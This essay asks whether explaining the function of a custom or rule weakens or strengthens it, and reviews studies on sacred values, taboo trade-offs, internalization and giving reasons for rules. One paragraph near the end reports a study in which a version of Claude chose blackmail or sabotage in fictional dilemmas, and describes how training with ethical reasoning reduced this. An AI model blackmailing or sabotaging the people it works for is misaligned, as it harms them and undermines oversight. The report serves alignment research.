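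In some of the experiments, a statement that committed the company to diversity without giving a reason did better than either the business case or the fairness case. The fairness case raised people's worry about stereotypes slightly, though less than half as much as the business case did. So a moral reason can also do some harm where readers might otherwise have taken the commitment for granted, perhaps because they wonder why the company felt it had to justify itself.

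These experiments come close to the case of a custom, because the companies' statements described a norm as useful and offered nobody any money. But Georgeac and Rattan measured how the norm looked to people it was meant to benefit, not whether the people who were supposed to follow it, such as hiring managers, became less committed to it. An explanation can therefore do damage without weakening the motive to follow a norm. The benefit of shiva, for example, depends partly on why the mourners think the visitors have come. A widow who hears that her neighbours are visiting to keep the community together may be less comforted by their company, even if just as many of them come.

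The source of the explanation probably matters too. A company that makes the business case for diversity is telling applicants about its own motives. Applicants would learn much less about why the company wants to hire them if a sociologist observed that diverse companies make more money. Similarly, a widow can read Durkheim without changing her opinion of her neighbours, but her opinion of one of them might change if he cited Durkheim to explain why he had come.

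### Telling children that a food is useful

In *If It's Useful and You Know It, Do You Eat?*, Maimaran and Fishbach (2014) tested whether young children like a food less when they hear what it is good for. In five experiments at a day-care centre in Evanston, Illinois, an experimenter read children aged three to five a picture story about a girl who has a snack. In some versions, the snack made her strong, or she knew it would help her learn to read or count. The experimenter then offered the children the same snack, except in the third experiment, which used wooden carrots and had the children say how many they would want to eat.

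| Benefit in the story | Snack | Average with the benefit | Average without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being strong (first experiment) | Crackers | 3.1 | 9.1 |
| Being strong (second experiment) | Crackers | 4.7 | 10.0 |
| Learning to read | Wooden carrots | 3.6 | 7.1 |
| Learning to count | Carrots | 7.6 grams | 17.1 grams |
| Learning to count | Crackers | 5.3 | 10.8 |

Maimaran and Fishbach explain this by dilution, people's tendency to think that something serves a goal less well if it also serves another. Adults, for example, rate exercise as less effective for building muscle when they hear that it also helps with losing weight. The children apparently reasoned that a cracker that makes you strong can't taste very good. They probably didn't learn this from being made to eat vegetables, because most children that age didn't think carrots had anything to do with reading or counting.

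Dilution could affect customs as well. A man who learns that visiting mourners is good for the community might begin to doubt that it does much for the dead. This would complicate the advice to give several reasons for a rule, since each added reason could make the others seem weaker. But people judge a cracker as a means to an end, by how well it works. A man who visits because he owes it to the dead isn't comparing methods, so hearing about a second benefit gives him less reason to doubt the first.

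The differences in the table are roughly one standard deviation, several times larger than the effects on moral conviction. But the experiments were small, with about 20 children in most groups, and all the children came from the same centre. Only one of the three measures of how much the children liked the crackers showed a difference. Other researchers have had different results. *Encouraging children to eat more fruit and vegetables* found that children aged 6 to 11 ate more fruit and vegetables after hearing that these were healthy. It suggests that a health message helps when children already think of the food as healthy and puts them off when they are less sure what kind of food it is. *Development and Proof-of-Concept Evaluation of a Sensory Science-Based Model for Product Development* describes a study in which calling a vegetable "super healthy" did not affect children's willingness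 to eat it.

The result most relevant to customs came two weeks after the first experiment, when Maimaran and Fishbach offered crackers again to 35 of the children, this time without a story. Those who had earlier heard that the crackers made Tara strong now ate 7.3 on average, and those who had heard that they were yummy ate 7.9, a difference that could easily be chance. About half the children remembered the story's claim, and they ate about as much as those who had forgotten it. Maimaran and Fishbach conclude that children ate less in the first experiment because they were paying attention to the benefit, not because they knew about it.

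If adults respond to customs in the same way, reading an explanation of shiva in March would not affect someone's motive for visiting a neighbour in May. A shopkeeper whose theory of honesty distracts her just as she is about to confess would be more likely to lose her motive than one who learned the theory years ago and hardly thinks of it. A rabbi who repeated the explanation at every house of mourning would be more likely to weaken the custom than one who gave a lecture once a year. This is a lot to infer from 35 children eating crackers, but it fits Smyth's view that people damage a disposition by regulating it according to its consequences.

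### Which of these effects could an explanation have?

An explanation might change how people see their situation. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If it is rejected, neither gets anything. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes describe an experiment in which Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues called the game the "Exchange Game" and the players sellers and buyers. The players became less generous, although the new names did not change what anyone stood to gain. So words alone can change how people see a situation, and this seems to be the effect that explanation alone is most likely to have. A sociologist who describes funeral visits as an exchange of services invites people to think of them as something they can buy or decline.

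However, some experiments have found no effect of names, and in others the new name seems to have changed what people expected the other players to do, not what they wanted to do themselves. Talk of markets doesn't always make people less cooperative either. In one experiment, people who had seen words about markets and exchange were more willing to trust a partner than people who had seen unrelated words.

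A second possibility is that people lose a way of expressing who they are. In an experiment that Bowles and Polanía-Reyes mention, children under two eagerly helped an adult who couldn't reach something. After the adult rewarded them with a toy, they helped 40% less often. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes suggest that rewards can make an act express obedience rather than a person's own choice. A reward also makes generosity harder for others to recognise, because they can suppose the helper acted for the money.

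An explanation gives the visitor no reward, so by itself it shouldn't have this effect. But who is supposed to benefit affects how a visit looks. If a book says that visits comfort the family, a visitor still looks kind. If it says that people visit mourners so that others will come to their own families' funerals, every visit begins to look like an investment, and a generous person can no longer show her generosity by visiting. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes describe a model in which this kind of misreading has lasting effects. People tend to adopt the values they think are common, so if they mistake generous acts for selfish ones, fewer of them will grow up generous. An experiment lasting an hour or two can't test this, but it can show whether an effect outlasts its cause. In one experiment, people who had previously received incentives to contribute to a common fund later gave 26% less without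 them than people who had never received any.

People also draw conclusions about whoever introduces an incentive. Ernst Fehr and Bettina Rockenbach had German students play a game in which an investor sends money to a trustee, the experimenter triples it, and the trustee decides how much to send back. Some investors could threaten a fine if the trustee returned too little. The threat showed distrust, and trustees returned less when investors made it. Investors who chose not to make it earned 50% more than those who did. An anthropologist who explains a custom isn't threatening anybody, but if a rabbi who has always called visiting a duty suddenly starts listing its benefits, his congregation may think he no longer expects duty to be enough.

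Finally, people may learn something about how others behave. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes note that when tax authorities announce harsher penalties, they can unwittingly let the public know that cheating is common. Punctual parents in Haifa may likewise have learned from the notice that others were coming late. Explaining a custom's function does not by itself reveal how others behave. If a biologist tells a village that closing the reef lets the fish breed, the villagers learn nothing about how many households go out at night. But if she adds that she came because the catch is falling, they will start to wonder which of their neighbours have been fishing.

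## What happens when a sacred value is defended by its benefits?

Suppose a tour company offers to pay the fishing village to open its reef during the two months when the reef belongs to the ancestors. Villagers who see the closure as good management will ask how much the company is offering, while those who see it as sacred may tell the company to leave. If the biologist's explanation leads people to stop seeing the closure as sacred and start seeing it as good management, it makes the closure negotiable, even if nobody has started fishing at night.

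In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) define a sacred value as one that a community treats as infinitely or transcendently important, and so refuses to compare with ordinary goods or trade for them. It need not be religious. Racial equality can be sacred to liberals, and individual autonomy to radical libertarians. The definition concerns what people profess, and their choices may show that they are willing to trade the value after all.

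### Three kinds of trade-off

In a routine trade-off, someone exchanges money for something that people ordinarily buy and sell, such as a house or a lawyer's services. A taboo trade-off is between a sacred value and an ordinary one, such as a child's life and money. A tragic trade-off is between two sacred values, such as one child's life and another's.

According to Fiske and Tetlock's *Taboo Trade-offs*, people who are asked what their children or friendships are worth in money find the question offensive as well as hard. A mother who works out what she would accept for her son has failed him, whatever the figure. On this theory, people take offence when someone applies market rules to a relationship that has other rules, as when a guest offers to pay for his dinner instead of inviting his host back. If so, calling funeral visits an exchange of services might also offend the people who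 make them.

Tetlock and colleagues tested these ideas on 127 students from political groups, asking them about routine purchases and about sales of things like human organs, votes and adoption rights. On a seven-point scale of outrage, the taboo sales averaged 4.5 and the routine ones 2.7. Neither kind bothered libertarians much. Mainstream liberals and conservatives were also more willing to campaign against a fictitious proposal to legalise the sale of adoption rights if they had just read the list of taboo sales. The researchers call this moral cleansing, because people seem to reaffirm a value after merely thinking about a violation of it.

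In their next experiment, 228 people read about Robert, a hospital director who could save a five-year-old, Johnny, with a liver transplant. In the taboo version, the operation would cost $1 million that the hospital could otherwise spend on equipment and salaries. In the tragic version, another boy needed the same liver. The table shows the average outrage at Robert's decision, on a scale from 1 to 7.

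| Robert's decision | Made quickly | Made after long thought |
|---|---|---|
| Saves Johnny and spends the money | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| Keeps the money and lets Johnny die | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Saves Johnny and lets the other boy die | 4.43 | 3.05 |
| Saves the other boy and lets Johnny die | 4.31 | 3.33 |

Readers thought worse of Robert when he hesitated before choosing Johnny over the money, even though they wanted him to choose Johnny, but they thought better of him for hesitating when he had to choose between two children. People who read the taboo version, in which he weighed Johnny against the money, were also more willing to volunteer for an organ donation campaign, perhaps because they felt tainted or because the story had shown them that organs were scarce.

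A person who defends a sacred custom by weighing its benefits against its drawbacks could lose trust in the same way. Bet On It's *Tetlock and Taboo* describes a related study of politicians' arguments about abortion. Politicians who discussed the trade-off in its complexity lost the trust of their own side and gained little from the other. They did better only with people who were deeply ambivalent.

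Another experiment by Tetlock and colleagues involved no price, which makes it more like a functional explanation. They asked students about claims that applied everyday cause and effect to the life of Jesus. One claim was that if Joseph had not believed the angel, Jesus would have grown up without a father and had a different personality. Christian fundamentalists rejected these claims most firmly and were angriest about them, though they accepted the same reasoning about ordinary people. They also said they intended to do more for religious causes in the coming year. So a secular way of thinking about something sacred seems to have strengthened their stated commitment, at least while they were filling in the questionnaire.

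### Offering money for sacred land

The participants in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) had far more at stake. The researchers surveyed Jewish settlers, Palestinian refugees and Palestinian students in the West Bank and Gaza. Half the students supported Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, two Islamist groups. The researchers presented hypothetical peace deals that all the participants opposed, and counted a value as sacred if a person refused to trade it for peace however much their people would gain.

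Each person responded to one of three versions of a deal. The first required a painful concession, the second added a benefit, and the third replaced the benefit with a symbolic concession by the other side. The table gives one deal for each group.

| Group | Share holding the value sacred | Concession demanded | Added benefit | Symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 601 settlers | 46% | Give up 99% of the West Bank | $1 billion a year from the United States for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to return to homes in Israel |
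| 719 students | 54% | Give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | $1,000 a year from Israel to each family for ten years | Israel declares that it gives up its sacred right to the West Bank |
| 535 refugees | About 80% | Give up the right to return to homes in Israel | $1 billion a year from the United States and Europe for 100 years | Israel gives up its sacred right to the West Bank |

The added benefit made settlers and students who strongly opposed a concession, but did not hold the value sacred, less angry and less supportive of violent opposition, as an economist would expect. Those who held the value sacred became angrier and more supportive of violence, as did the refugees who held theirs sacred. Money had this effect in some versions, and in others so did a life of peace and prosperity, free of the other side's violence, which nobody would be ashamed to want.

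Among people who held the value sacred, symbolic concessions roughly halved the odds that the students would express intense anger and disgust, and cut to a quarter the odds that the settlers would intensely support violence. The concessions didn't make people more confident that a deal would succeed, so they probably worked by showing respect. Ginges and colleagues quote Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas leader, who said that if Israel apologised for 1948, "then we can talk about negotiating over our right of return". An apology might therefore make people willing to negotiate over a sacred value when a payment could not. *Reframing Sacred Values* suggests other ways to overcome such obstacles, based on surveys of the same three populations and interviews with leaders.

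The researchers randomly assigned people to see each version, so the added benefit must have caused the extra anger. But they measured participants' reactions to the deals and did not check afterwards whether the land or the right of return had become more sacred to the participants.

### Iran's nuclear programme

A value can become sacred quickly. *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program* (Dehghani, Atran and colleagues, 2010) surveyed 1,997 Iranians online, most of them men with degrees. Of the 1,418 who answered questions about nuclear energy, 14% said Iran should not stop developing it however great the benefits. Respondents all considered a deal in which Iran and Israel would both give up their programmes. Some were told that the United Nations would also pay Iran $40 billion, and others that it would impose more sanctions if Iran refused.

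Among people who held nuclear energy sacred, both the payment and the threat lowered approval of the deal and raised the anger they expected from other Iranians. The fall in approval was barely distinguishable from chance, but the rise in expected anger was clearer. Reactions hardly changed among people who did not hold nuclear energy sacred. The researchers also found that suspicion of a trick did not explain the result.

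Another 579 Iranians answered the same questions about nuclear weapons. The 75 people (13%) who held these sacred also disliked the deal, but the payment and the threat made no difference to them. Dehghani and colleagues point out that participants linked energy more closely than weapons to national value and religious duty. However, the direct comparison between the two programmes was inconclusive. Money may offend people less in the case of weapons, or the second survey may have included too few people who held weapons sacred to detect the offence.

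### Recent work on devotion and rules

In *What Sustains Wars* (2025), the anthropologist Scott Atran extends this research to explain why some people fight on when they seem certain to lose. He calls them devoted actors, people whose identity has fused with their group's and who will not bargain over its sacred values. When Germany invaded the Soviet Union, Stalin called on people to fight for Mother Russia, not for communism, and halted his campaign to eliminate the Orthodox Church. On Atran's account, the call was useful to Stalin, but it worked because people loved their country. Stalin therefore had good reason to promote love of country for its benefits, but no reason to cite those benefits when defending it in public.

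This reading is plausible, though a historian who knows which side held out can easily find devotion there. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief*, a 2026 review, reports two brain studies in which regions involved in deliberation were less active when people expressed willingness to fight and die for sacred values than for other values. But the researchers had selected people with extreme views, so the results may not apply to someone who keeps a day of rest or visits mourners.

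In *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025) tested more directly what happens when people see that a rule has benefits. Across four experiments, 2,328 people faced dilemmas in which a moral rule favoured one option and cost–benefit reasoning favoured the other. After each choice, they read about the outcome. For some participants, following the rule always turned out well, and for others, breaking it did.

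In the first experiment, people who saw the rules succeed chose to break them 56% of the time at the start and 44% after a dozen more dilemmas. Among those who saw the rules fail, the figure rose from 52% to 68%. Good results can therefore strengthen people's reliance on rules, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to defend a custom by its benefits, but bad results can weaken it. If a villager keeps off the reef because the catch has been good, a few bad years may change his mind, even if the closure did not cause them. The dilemmas did not involve anything the participants had declared sacred, so we cannot tell from them whether a believer would learn in the same way.

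### When people accept the trade

Tetlock (2003) reports in *Thinking the unthinkable* that people who say they won't compromise on a sacred value often do when someone presents a taboo trade-off as a routine or tragic one. In earlier research, he found that people softened their opposition to the sale of organs if they became convinced that it would save lives, that the poor would get help to buy organs, and that nobody would have to sell one out of desperation. These conditions turned the sale of organs for money into a tragic choice between sacred goods, or perhaps a routine transaction with safeguards.

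Bet On It reports that about 90% of people in this research opposed markets in organs and adoptions, mostly because the rich would benefit, the poor would sell in desperation, or other solutions might exist. The researchers then described a market that people would use only after every other method had failed, with vouchers for the poor and a high guaranteed income for everyone. About 60% still opposed it. If both figures are shares of everyone asked, about a third of the opponents changed their minds once the proposal met their practical objections, and the rest had other reasons as well.

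In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, Baron and Leshner (2000) define protected values as those that people say they would not give up for any benefit, and call them "strong opinions, weakly held". They asked 63 people whether acts such as causing the extinction of a fish species could ever be acceptable. Some participants then had to take half of the acts and think of a benefit that would justify each one. The share of these acts that they ruled out completely fell from 48% to 34%, while for the other acts it stayed at about 46%. In another experiment, people accepted violations of their protected values more than half the time when the violation had a one-in-ten-million chance of causing a single instance of harm.

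That description may suit opinions about dolphins and old-growth forests better than it suits opinions about the right of return. The instructions also hinted that people could find a good enough benefit if they tried. Many of the concessions were tragic trade-offs. In the first of these experiments, people withdrew 17 absolute refusals after thinking of a justification, and in nine of these cases they had imagined saving more of the same thing, such as sacrificing one species to save several. Someone who would make that trade may still refuse to sacrifice a species for money.

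Such conflicts can weaken even a strong taboo in war. Dolan (2013), in *Unthinkable and Tragic*, argues that a taboo on a weapon can lose its hold on individuals when it conflicts with another norm. He examines the American general George Marshall's proposal to use chemical weapons. A commander who would never use gas to save money might consider using it to save his soldiers.

### Rejecting a defence and accepting it

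Suppose a politician tells a religious settler that Israel should keep the West Bank because it is a useful military buffer. The settler may reject this argument and reply that God promised the land whether or not it is useful. His commitment is then at least as strong as before. Or he may accept the argument and come to think of the land as a buffer, in which case a foreign guarantee of Israel's security could become a reason to give the land up. Only acceptance erodes the value, but an angry rejection is more noticeable, and an observer could easily mistake it for a sign that the value has weakened.

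The studies mostly found that people rejected attempts to put a price on a value they already held sacred. Settlers, refugees and students resented the payments, and research on moral cleansing suggests that people rally to a value they think is under threat. The evidence for acceptance comes mainly from milder cases, in which people had not thought much about a value, had given practical reasons for it that someone could answer, or were weighing it against another sacred value.

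The anger in these experiments is a poor guide to how people would react to a functional explanation, because each deal offered a benefit for abandoning a value, whereas an explanation describes a benefit of keeping it. A settler who is furious at an offer of money for the land may be pleased to hear that the land also protects him. For people who care about a custom without holding it sacred, its benefits should be one more reason to keep it, since benefits moved people like them in the peace deals. An explanation could still undermine a sacred value, though, because someone who would refuse a bribe on the spot might gradually change his reasons for holding the value without noticing.

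An explanation might undermine a value by making it look man-made. Then Do Better's *Taboo Cognition, Tetlock* quotes Tetlock as saying that philosophers since Aristotle have suspected that people more readily obey moral codes they think rest on something higher than human convention. He presents this as speculation, and the experiments on deals did not test it.

Suppose the tour company returns with a better offer, promising to restock the reef from a hatchery every year. A villager who now believes the closure was only meant to let fish breed no longer has a reason to refuse. His neighbour accepts everything the biologist said about the fish but still thinks the reef belongs to the ancestors for those two months, so she can admire the hatchery and still turn the company down.

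## When does giving the reason for a rule strengthen it?

After the biologist's talk, one villager was ready to trade the reef closure for a hatchery. Parents, by contrast, explain rules every day in the hope of strengthening them. A mother who tells her son why he mustn't hit his sister wants him to keep the rule when she is out of the room and eventually to hold it as his own, a process psychologists call internalization. If explaining can achieve this, it strengthens a rule when no one is watching, which is when a free rider would break it.

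### Children left alone with the toys

The American psychologist Martin Hoffman distinguished three ways parents respond when a child misbehaves. They can use their power, by smacking him or taking away a treat, they can turn cold, or they can point out what he has done to somebody else, which Hoffman called induction. In *Parent Discipline and the Child's Moral Development* (1967), he and Herbert Saltzstein found that middle-class children whose mothers often used induction tended to feel more guilt about wrongdoing and to be more considerate. Children whose mothers relied on power tended to do worse. The pattern was much weaker in working-class families.

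Hoffman thought that induction works by directing the child's attention to the victim. A boy who hears that he made his sister cry looks at her, feels sorry for her, and then feels guilty because he caused it. A parent may need to use some pressure to make him listen, but if he is frightened he thinks only about himself. Years later he remembers the idea but not who gave it to him, so it seems to be his own.

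The mother in this account is talking about one crying girl, not about what the rule against hitting does for society. Adam Smith thought that people condemn most wrongs for the sake of a particular victim, like this girl.

In a 1969 study, Ross Parke, another American psychologist, tested the effect of giving a reason. Boys of about seven learned not to touch certain attractive toys because a buzzer sounded when they reached for one. Some also heard that the experimenter had no others like them and couldn't use them any more if they broke. The experimenter then left each boy alone with the toys while an observer watched through a one-way mirror. Boys who had heard the reason touched the toys less. Among boys given no reason, how much they touched the toys depended a good deal on how loud the buzzer had been and how promptly it had sounded. These details mattered much less among boys who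 had heard the reason.

Children also had to understand the reason. In later experiments, three-year-olds stayed away from a toy more reliably when told that it might break than when told that it belonged to another child. Five-year-olds responded to both reasons. Children learn that things break by dropping them, but ownership is a convention, as Hume said, and three-year-olds have only begun to learn it.

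Parke's boys were alone for a quarter of an hour, just after learning the rule. It is harder to establish whether years of reasoning make a child more conscientious, because parents may reason more with children who listen, and calm parents may simply have calm children. Vasquez, Patall and colleagues (2015), in *Parent Autonomy Support, Academic Achievement, and Psychosocial Functioning*, pooled 36 studies of parents who support their children's autonomy, a style that includes giving reasons. These parents' children did better at school and were psychologically healthier, but the findings are associations, and the children may have influenced the parents.

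A larger analysis has the same weakness. Ryan, Duineveld and Di Domenico (2023) report that James Donald and colleagues combined 138 studies and found that people who felt more autonomous also behaved more helpfully (a correlation of 0.28). People who felt pressured behaved slightly worse towards others (a correlation of 0.16). But in studies that followed people over time, the effect of pressure was indistinguishable from zero, and the analysis included only one intervention study, too few to establish causation.

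Research on teenagers bears a little more directly on the question. Vansteenkiste, Aelterman and colleagues (2018), in *Fostering Personal Meaning and Self-relevance*, review studies in which adolescents accepted a prohibition more readily if they thought their parents had given a sensible reason and respected their point of view. Those who described their parents this way also identified more strongly with the prohibition over the following year and were less inclined to defy it. Measuring the change over a year strengthens the evidence, but the researchers relied on the teenagers' own accounts of their parents. A girl who already half agrees that she should avoid a certain friend is more likely to remember her parents' reasons as sensible.

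### A reason for doing something dull

In *Facilitating Internalization* (1994), Edward Deci and colleagues gave university students the boring task of watching a screen and pressing a key whenever a dot of light appeared. The experimenter told some students why the task might be useful to them, acknowledged to some that it was dull, and phrased the instructions to some as invitations rather than orders. Students who heard more of these things felt they had more choice, valued the task more, and continued it longer when they were free to stop.

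A few students continued without this encouragement, but how long they continued was unrelated to whether they valued the task. Deci and other self-determination theorists explain this by distinguishing degrees of internalization. A man who visits mourners only because the neighbours would otherwise complain has not internalized the rule. If he goes because he would feel guilty if he stayed home, he has taken the rule in but hasn't fully accepted it. If he thinks the visit matters and cares about what it achieves, he has identified with the rule. On this theory, the students who continued without valuing the task probably did so out of guilt.

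That experiment combined several kinds of encouragement, so it is hard to say how much the reason contributed. Hyungshim Jang (2008) varied only the reason, telling some students but not others why a statistics lesson would be worth their effort. Students who heard the reason stayed engaged and understood the concepts better, while the others became less attentive as the lesson went on.

Steingut, Patall and Trimble (2017) combined 23 experiments of this kind in a meta-analysis. Vansteenkiste and colleagues report that people given a reason in these experiments felt moderately more autonomous and valued the task moderately more, and that their engagement and performance improved slightly. They did not feel closer to other people. They felt less competent, perhaps because hearing that a task is important made them worry more about doing it badly. Only a few experiments measured competence,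 so this finding is less certain.

The most awkward result is that reasons had no effect on autonomous motivation, the willingness to do something because one endorses or enjoys it. Internalization is supposed to produce this motivation. Valuing a task more and feeling freer while doing it may be steps towards it, but the experiments as a group do not show that reasons increased it.

Giving a reason also raised value and engagement more when the task was uninteresting. This makes sense because a student with no motive for watching dots can only gain one. A congregant who visits mourners because she owes it to the dead already has a motive, and an explanation could replace it. These experiments could hardly detect such a loss, because most participants had no comparable motive to begin with.

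Self-determination theorists also count identification as a success, although they classify it as a form of extrinsic motivation. Someone who has identified with a rule still follows it for its results, but she now cares about those results herself. This may be enough for a custom like shiva, since a visitor who cares about comforting the family does comfort them. It would not be enough for truthfulness if Queloz is right that truthfulness fails when everyone values it only for its usefulness.

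### Explained decisions and compliance with the law

Laws and workplace rules are closer to customs than dots on a screen are, because people have reasons to break them. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the American psychologist Tom Tyler had interviewers question 1,575 people in Chicago, and about half of them again a year later. People who considered the police and courts legitimate reported obeying the law more, even after Tyler allowed for how likely they thought they were to be caught. People's opinion of the authorities depended heavily on whether they thought their procedures were fair. On Tyler's theory, an official who explains a decision shows that she reached it fairly and takes the person she is dealing with seriously.

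If so, an explanation can win compliance even from people who gain nothing from the decision. Jerald Greenberg's *Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity* (1990) followed workers in manufacturing plants, some of whom had their pay cut by 15% for ten weeks. Theft rose during the cut, but it rose less in the plant where managers explained the reasons thoroughly and with evident regret than in the plant where they said little. This evidence is valuable because Greenberg measured dishonest behaviour when workers were tempted to steal. However, he compared whole plants, and the workers who heard the fuller explanation also got something close to an apology.

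Vansteenkiste and colleagues describe a study of a Canadian telecommunications company in which employees who thought management had explained why a reorganisation was necessary, and had communicated it considerately, were more willing to accept the changes 13 months later. That interval is unusually long for this research, but here too the employees themselves judged how well management had explained.

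In Queensland, drivers stopped for random breath tests had a higher opinion of the police when officers followed a script that explained the tests and asked for their views. Scottish police tried a similar approach, but drivers who encountered it were less satisfied than those who did not. Neither trial measured whether drivers later drank less before driving.

During the pandemic, researchers could test explanations of a new rule on a very large scale. In *A Global Experiment on Motivating Social Distancing During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Legate, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) assigned 25,718 people in 89 countries to read a message that encouraged them to make a considered choice, a message that shamed them, or nothing. The message encouraging choice produced less defiance than the shaming one, but neither changed how far people personally endorsed distancing or how much of it they intended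 to do. By then most participants had heard the reasons many times, and Vansteenkiste and colleagues suspect that a familiar reason achieves little and may irritate people.

Research on environmental behaviour has also been disappointing. Ryan and colleagues mention an unpublished dissertation by Richard Osbaldiston (2005) that rated programmes by whether they relied on incentives, guilt or the value of the behaviour. The ratings did not predict which programmes worked.

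### Whose benefit the reason mentions

Some of these differences may depend on what the reason was about. In *It's Not All About Me* (2011), Adam Grant and David Hofmann put signs beside the soap and gel dispensers in a hospital. Some signs said that hand washing would protect staff from disease, and others said it would protect patients. Staff used more soap and gel where the signs mentioned patients, but not where they mentioned the staff's own health. A second experiment, in which observers secretly watched the staff, gave the same result.

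*Don't Get It or Don't Spread It* (Jordan, Yoeli and Rand, 2021) tested whether people would take more precautions against COVID-19 to protect themselves or to protect the public. In mid-March 2020, Americans who read about the public benefits expressed stronger intentions to take precautions than those who read about the personal benefits. In the second half of April, both messages worked about equally well.

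Personal benefits also differ in their effects. In experiments that Vansteenkiste and colleagues review, 11- and 12-year-olds read a text more attentively and understood it better if they had heard that the subject mattered for their health than if they had heard that it mattered for their looks. In another experiment, people who read about recycling became more involved and performed better if they had heard only that it would help them contribute to the community than if they had also heard that it would save them money. So an extra reason can make a good one less effective, much as practical arguments slightly lowered moral conviction in the experiments by Kodapanakkal and colleagues.

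| What the reason named | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Loss or harm to another person | Parke's irreplaceable toys | Boys touched them less when alone |
| Loss or harm to another person | Hospital signs about patients | Staff cleaned their hands more |
| Benefit to the person complying | Hospital signs about staff | No reliable change |
| Benefit to the person complying | Jang's statistics lesson | Students stayed engaged |
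| Benefit to the public | Pandemic messages in March 2020 | Stronger intentions than with personal benefits |
| Benefit to the public | Reading about recycling | More involvement than when money was also mentioned |

The last two rows come closest to a functional explanation, but one of those studies measured intentions and the other measured how well people read a text. None of the experiments in the table measured whether people followed a rule after being told why their community keeps it, including what would happen if many of them broke it.

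This gap matters because a reason about a victim and a reason about a function apply differently to a single exception. A nurse who skips the gel may infect the patient in the next bed, so the reason on the sign applies to her every time. A villager who learns that the closure lets fish breed can reply that one boat makes no difference. The biologist who told him that he was taking next year's food from the neighbours restated the function as a harm to them, and the evidence on hand-washing and on children suggests that this was a good way to put it. But she would have had to exaggerate, because one boat does very little harm to any neighbour.

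AI developers have also compared teaching rules with teaching the reasons behind them, although AI models learn differently from people because training changes their behaviour directly. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic studied a version of its model Claude that sometimes chose blackmail or sabotage in fictional dilemmas. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to do so reduced the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more data to about 1%. A dataset one twenty-eighth the size, in which Claude advised people facing dilemmas of their own, produced the same improvement. This training also carried over better to a separate, broader assessment than training on cases like the test. However, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team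 priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The experiment also provides little evidence about sociological explanations, because the reasons were ethical and Claude practised giving them, whereas most people who learn what a custom does only hear or read about it.

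### What makes a reason work

Reasons seem to help most when people already accept the rule. Hospital staff know that they should wash their hands, so a sign about patients only has to remind them why. People who resent a rule may hear the same reason as pressure. In the meta-analysis by Steingut and colleagues, reasons increased engagement more when the speaker also acknowledged that the task was unpleasant, and reasons that left people feeling free worked better than controlling ones. Prior acceptance may not be essential, since the research on teenagers found much the same pattern for rules about friendships, which many teenagers consider none of their parents' business. But a rabbi has an easier task explaining shiva to congregants who already keep it than to people who think it a burden.

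People also have to believe the reason. Vansteenkiste and colleagues list five features that could make a reason more effective, such as being specific or new to the listener, but credibility is not among them. Researchers may take it for granted because participants have little cause to doubt an experimenter who says that a lesson is useful. People have more cause to doubt the reasons given for customs. A man who visits mourners because he has heard that it prevents prolonged grief may stop when he reads the funeral studies. If he used to visit out of duty, he might go back to doing so, unless he now sees the duty as a mere stand-in for the medical reason.

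Finally, the reason has to appeal to something the listener values. *Appealing to Motivation to Change Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior* (Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues) analysed 702 experimental tests of messages matched to what their recipients care about, and found that matching made them more persuasive on average. Vague reasons can fail to appeal to people's values and still put pressure on them. Pupils in a gym class who heard only that a new exercise was "important for their future" felt more guilt and anxiety about not trying, but didn't come to see the exercise as worthwhile for themselves.

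One way to find a reason that people value is to ask them. In experiments by Elizabeth Canning and Judith Harackiewicz (2015), students who lacked confidence in mathematics benefited most when they both heard reasons for learning a technique and came up with their own. A rabbi could similarly ask his congregation what they remember about the week after a death in their own family. A widow who recalls the neighbour who sat with her in the kitchen knows from experience that the visit helped, and she is thinking about a person rather than the cohesion of the community. Someone who has never been bereaved has to take her word for it.

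## Has explanation caused traditions to decline?

A widow who tells her congregation how the visits helped her is giving a reason for a tradition. The British sociologist Anthony Giddens thought that people who hold a tradition for such reasons no longer hold it as a tradition. He was describing changes in whole societies over centuries, which experiments with toys or hospital signs cannot reproduce. Other theorists have also linked the decline of old customs to modern ways of thinking, but they disagree about what causes the decline, and several do not blame explanation.

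### Disenchantment

In his 1917 lecture *Science as a Vocation*, the German sociologist Max Weber described the modern world as disenchanted. He meant that modern people believe they could find out about the conditions they live in if they wanted to, and that they can in principle master everything by calculation. He did not mean that they know more about those conditions. Most passengers on a streetcar have no idea what makes it move, and he bet that the economists in his audience would disagree about how money can buy things. According to Ethika Politika (2017), the grammar of the original German shows that Weber was reporting the modern belief, not endorsing it.

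If Weber was right, a custom can weaken before anyone has explained it. A fisherman who never heard the biologist's talk may assume that some biologist could account for the reef closure, and so feel less awe. But Weber's main example was magic, which people no longer need to master spirits because they can use technical means instead. That applies to a farmer who buys an irrigation pump and stops going to the rain ceremony, but much less to a son who weeps for his father, since he wasn't trying to control anything.

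The historian of religion Jason Josephson-Storm argues in *The Myth of Disenchantment* (2017) that modern people's supposed loss of belief in magic and spirits is largely a myth. Such beliefs are still common in Europe and America, as is belief in ghosts, and even Marie Curie attended séances. If he is right, there is no general loss of belief to explain. This is a good reply to the claim that science has abolished belief in the supernatural, but it is weaker evidence that customs have survived, because people can go on believing in spirits after they have stopped meeting to honour them.

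### Reasons and official uses

Giddens developed his claim in a 1990 book and in the essay "Living in a Post-Traditional Society" (1994). He argued that modern people constantly examine their practices and change them in light of what they learn, a habit he called reflexivity. He called a tradition that people justify in this way "tradition in sham clothing". On this view, wearing a headscarf is a choice for a woman today in a way it was not for her great-grandmother.

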